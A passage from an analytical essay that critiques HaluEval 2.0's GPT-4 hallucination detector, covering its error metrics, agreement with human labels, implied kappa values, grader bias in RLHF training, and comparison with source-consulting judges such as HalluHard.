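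The paper's claim that adding example answers to the prompt reduces hallucination is weaker. When the prompt included examples that ChatGPT had written itself, the share of its biomedical answers containing an error (MaHR) fell from 48.75% to 38.10%, but the average share of false statements per answer (MiHR) rose from 14.03% to 18.30%.

MiHR is better than MaHR for comparing models that write at different lengths, though it doesn't show how much a model tells the user. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested how length affects FActScore, a similar per-statement score, by cutting a long-winded model's answers to ten sentences, and the score changed only from 41.3 to 42.7. But a model can also improve such a score by making fewer and safer claims. *VeriFastScore* guards against this with a score that also depends on how many checkable claims an answer makes, compared with the median across models.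 HaluEval 2.0 makes no such adjustment, and Li and colleagues don't report the average number of statements per answer, which would show how much of the difference between two models' MaHRs comes from length.

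## How much does the reported agreement with human judges show?

Li and colleagues checked the detector against human labels on the 1,000 questions of the test subset. ChatGPT answered each question, and human labellers first marked whether the answer was relevant. If it was, they labelled each of its factual statements using the six error types. Two people labelled every sample, and a third checked the result. The detector matched the human labels in 92.6% of cases in biomedicine, 94.7% in finance, 92.7% in science, 91.5% in education and 93.9% in the open domain.

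Li and colleagues conclude that the detector is highly reliable. A thousand answers is a large sample for this kind of test, and the agreement rates are similar across five quite different domains. But how strongly those rates support the conclusion depends on some details of the comparison and on how many of the statements were false.

### What the matching rate counts

The January 2024 text doesn't define a "case". The labellers worked on both answers and statements, so the matching rate could be a share of either. Statements seem more likely, because the detector labels statements. Four of the five rates aren't multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with exactly 200 answers per domain, but this doesn't rule out answers, because 200 was only an average and irrelevant answers were excluded. If the rates refer to answers, each has a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points,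 and the differences between domains mean little.

It is also unclear how Li and colleagues matched GPT-4's labels with the human labellers', since the two sets differ. If GPT-4 labels an invented book title Unknown and a human labeller marks it as unverifiable, they agree about the book, but only the human has recorded a hallucination. The matching rate would depend on whether Li and colleagues counted such pairs as matches, counted them as mismatches or excluded them.

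The text gives no figure for how often the two labellers agreed with each other. A detector that matches their labels 93% of the time is about as good as another person if the labellers also agreed 93% of the time, but clearly worse if they agreed 99% of the time. Many of the biomedical and scientific questions need specialist knowledge, so it would also help to know who the labellers were and what sources they consulted.

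To be compared statement by statement, GPT-4 and the human judges must work from the same list of statements. If GPT-4 drew up that list, the comparison tests only how it judges the statements, and any false statement it failed to extract would not count as an error.

### Agreement when most statements are true

Most of ChatGPT's statements are true, so a judge can agree with people most of the time without finding any errors. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT's MiHR on the science part of the test subset was 6.39%. If about that share of its statements were false, a judge that accepted everything would match the labellers 93.6% of the time, slightly more often than the detector, which matched them 92.7% of the time.

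Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If both sides call a share h of the statements false, then pₑ = h² + (1 − h)². In science, h = 0.0639 makes pₑ about 0.88, and κ = (0.927 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.39.

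The table repeats the calculation for each domain. It is an illustration, because Li and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were misses (false statements the detector accepted) and how many were false alarms (true statements it rejected). The calculation assumes the labellers found the same share of false statements as the detector, which makes misses and false alarms equally common. It also uses MiHR, an average over answers, in place of the share of all statements that are false.

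| Domain | Detector's matching rate | Matching rate if a judge never answers False | Implied kappa | Implied share of false statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 92.6% | 86% | 0.69 | 74% |
| Finance | 94.7% | 86% | 0.77 | 80% |
| Science | 92.7% | 94% | 0.39 | 43% |
| Education | 91.5% | 83% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Open domain | 93.9% | 82% | 0.79 | 83% |

In four domains the detector does much better than a judge that accepts every statement, though it would miss between a sixth and a quarter of the false ones. In science it would miss more than half. Kappa can make agreement look poor when one label is rare, so the last column is probably easier to interpret.

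The science result doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal error rates. In the most favourable case, the detector raised no false alarms, so every disagreement was a miss. The labellers would then have found 13.7% of the statements false, and the detector would have caught 47% of those, with a kappa of 0.60. Any false alarms would lower both the share caught and the kappa.

The unit of matching makes a bigger difference, enough to decide whether the science result is good or poor. If the matching rates refer to answers, the relevant error rate is MaHR, which was 24.14% for science and between 46.84% and 59.77% in the other domains. The implied kappas then range from 0.80 in science to 0.89 in finance, which would be strong agreement.

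Earlier evidence on GPT-4 fits the less favorable reading. In the FacTool experiments, GPT-4 without search caught 61% of the false claims. That is within the range in the table, although those experiments used different claims.

### Answers from other models

The labellers read only ChatGPT's answers, but Li and colleagues used the detector to score ten other models on the full question set and several more in later experiments. The more the detector's errors vary from model to model, the less comparable the scores are.

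Let s be the share of false statements that the detector catches, and f the share of true statements that it wrongly rejects. If a model's true error rate is h, the detector reports a rate of

s × h + f × (1 − h).

For biomedicine, the implied values are about 74% for s and 4% for f. A model with a true error rate of 14% gets a reported rate of 14%, while one with a true rate of 30% gets about 25%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 11, but the models' order stays the same.

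This is a good argument for the detector. If s and f are the same for every model, the detector's errors can make two models look more alike but can't systematically reverse their order, and chance errors largely average out over hundreds of answers. Li and colleagues concede that relying on GPT-4 may cause "some minor errors". That description is reasonable for comparing models whose error rates differ widely, but less so for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

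However, there are reasons to expect s and f to differ. OpenAI developed both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and if the two learned the same misconception, GPT-4 will accept it in ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 may be better at catching mistakes it doesn't share, in which case the scores favour ChatGPT. Li and colleagues' selection of questions probably has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured either effect. Newer models can also correctly describe events from after GPT-4's training data end, and GPT-4 may label those statements False.

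Li and colleagues use GPT-4 as a judge even though they write, citing the recognition tests from the first HaluEval, that LLMs are "poor at recognizing hallucinations in text". This doesn't refute the detector, because those results don't include GPT-4 and errors planted to be plausible may be harder to spot than ordinary ones. But the case for the detector then depends on GPT-4 being much better than ChatGPT at this task, which the human comparison was supposed to establish.

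### Whether automatic checkers rank models correctly

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested how well automatic checkers estimate error rates and rank models. They compared five checkers, including GPT-4-turbo (a later version of GPT-4), with human labels from 11 datasets, which they divided into 14. The checkers had to determine whether a supplied document supported a claim. Unlike the task in HaluEval 2.0, this did not require recalling facts.

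Their main measure, balanced accuracy, avoids the problem with raw agreement. It averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-4-turbo averaged 76.2%, and Bespoke-7B, a smaller open model trained for this task, averaged 77.4%. On FactCheck-GPT, which is closer to HaluEval 2.0 because its claims come from LLM answers, GPT-4-turbo reached 80%. Under the assumptions behind the table above, the HaluEval 2.0 detector would score from 70% in science to 90% in the open domain.

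Two checkers with nearly the same average, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, often flagged different claims as unsupported. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's two rates were almost the reverse. A researcher who read the flagged claims to learn what kinds of error a model makes could reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

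The estimated error rates were also unreliable, too high on some datasets and too low on others. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points. MaHR, like the second measure, is the share of responses with at least one error, so it is probably more sensitive than MiHR to the detector's mistakes.

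The checkers were more reliable at ranking models. On datasets with answers from at least six models, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the model pairs on average and Bespoke-7B misjudged 20%, either finding a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not show or missing one that they did. When people had found one model significantly better than another, no checker rated the worse one significantly higher. The large differences in HaluEval 2.0, such as ChatGPT's lead over Llama 2-Chat 7B, are therefore likely to be real, but differences of two or three points may not be.

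A checker can rank models correctly and still misjudge the size of the differences between them. When GPT-4-turbo checked a set of news summaries, it overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for models with about 7 billion parameters, but by 0.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. This is direct evidence that a checker's errors can depend on which model it is checking. If the HaluEval 2.0 detector errs in the same way, it exaggerates how much worse the small open models are.

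If s and f are known, one can correct a reported rate by solving the earlier equation for h. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. They measured the checker's errors on one model's answers and used them to correct the rates for the other five models. The average error in the estimates fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points on one part but rose on the other three, in one case from 3.9 to 15.3.

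The correction worked worst when they measured the checker on GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the fewest errors. It produced too few unsupported claims for them to estimate the checker's miss rate well, and they advise against calibrating on the best model. Li and colleagues validated their detector only on ChatGPT, which was among the most accurate models they tested. Including answers from one of the weaker open models would have given them more errors and a better estimate of how many the detector misses.

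Adjusting the checker's threshold worked better. Bespoke-7B gives each claim a score, so Godbole and Jia could choose the threshold that made the estimated error rate match the human one on the calibration examples. This reduced the average error on all four parts. The HaluEval 2.0 detector produces only the labels True, False and Unknown, so it has no threshold to adjust.

### GPT-4 as trainer and grader

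The detector's errors could become systematic in one of the paper's experiments, in which Li and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces hallucination. In ordinary RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

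This experiment used GPT-4 in place of people. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B answered questions from outside the test subset, and GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in each answer. If it found any, it rewrote the answer until it found none, for up to five rounds. The original answer and its rewrite became a training pair for the reward model, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. The detector, which also uses GPT-4, then scored the retrained models on the test subset.

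MaHR fell for both models in all five domains, and MiHR fell in nine of the ten comparisons. The improvement was largest in the open domain, where Vicuna's MaHR went from 64.52% to 53.75% and its MiHR from 30.31% to 25.78%. The exception was Alpaca in science, where MiHR rose from 13.15% to 13.83% and MaHR fell by less than one percentage point.

The training rewards a model for avoiding statements that GPT-4 labels false. Most of these probably are false, so some of the improvement is likely to be real. But the model also learns to avoid true statements that GPT-4 mislabels as false, and the training doesn't discourage errors that GPT-4 misses. A final score from GPT-4 rises when the model avoids those true statements, and it doesn't reflect the errors that remain. Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data, but this doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 is the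 judge in both training and testing.

The small effect of RLHF in science is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less effective in highly professional domains. If the detector catches only about half of the false statements in science, any real improvement would also look smaller than it is. Human labels for a few hundred answers from before and after RLHF would help to separate these explanations, but the existing labels cover only ChatGPT.

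### Checkers that consult sources

A judge that looks up evidence depends less on what its model learned in training. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built such a judge using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each of which leads into a longer conversation. The models being tested have to cite sources for their factual claims. Except on coding questions, where citations are rare, the judge extracts each claim and searches the web for it in up to five rounds. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text and decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

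In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited a real paper, but that paper requires that the answers not change over time. A judge working from memory could easily accept the claim because the cited title and authors are correct.

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. They also tested two other judges: an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, an earlier checker that uses only the snippets on a search results page.

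| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source is correct | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Fan and colleagues' test is much smaller than the one for HaluEval 2.0, and their judge's advantage over SAFE in judging support comes to about seven claims. But they report the agreement between people, and they give separate results for sources, the easy judgement, and content, the hard one. A single average would have hidden the judge's weaker performance on content behind its 97.0% on sources.

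These are also raw agreement rates, and here unsupported claims are often the majority. Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for four model configurations, where the share of research claims not supported by the cited source ranges from 29.5% to 83.9%. By the same calculation as before, the judge's 87.9% agreement implies a kappa between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on which of these rates applied to the ten answers. So access to full sources doesn't obviously produce better agreement than Li and colleagues reported. The judgements are harder, though, because checking a detail in a research paper takes more work than checking a phone's launch date.

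The sources make it possible to check claims that a model can't judge from memory. Without web search, 38.6% of the research claims by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a faulty reference and 83.9% lacked support from the source. With search, the figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. In many of the remaining failures, the model cited a real paper for a detail that isn't in it. The HaluEval 2.0 detector would need the paper's contents to label such a claim False.
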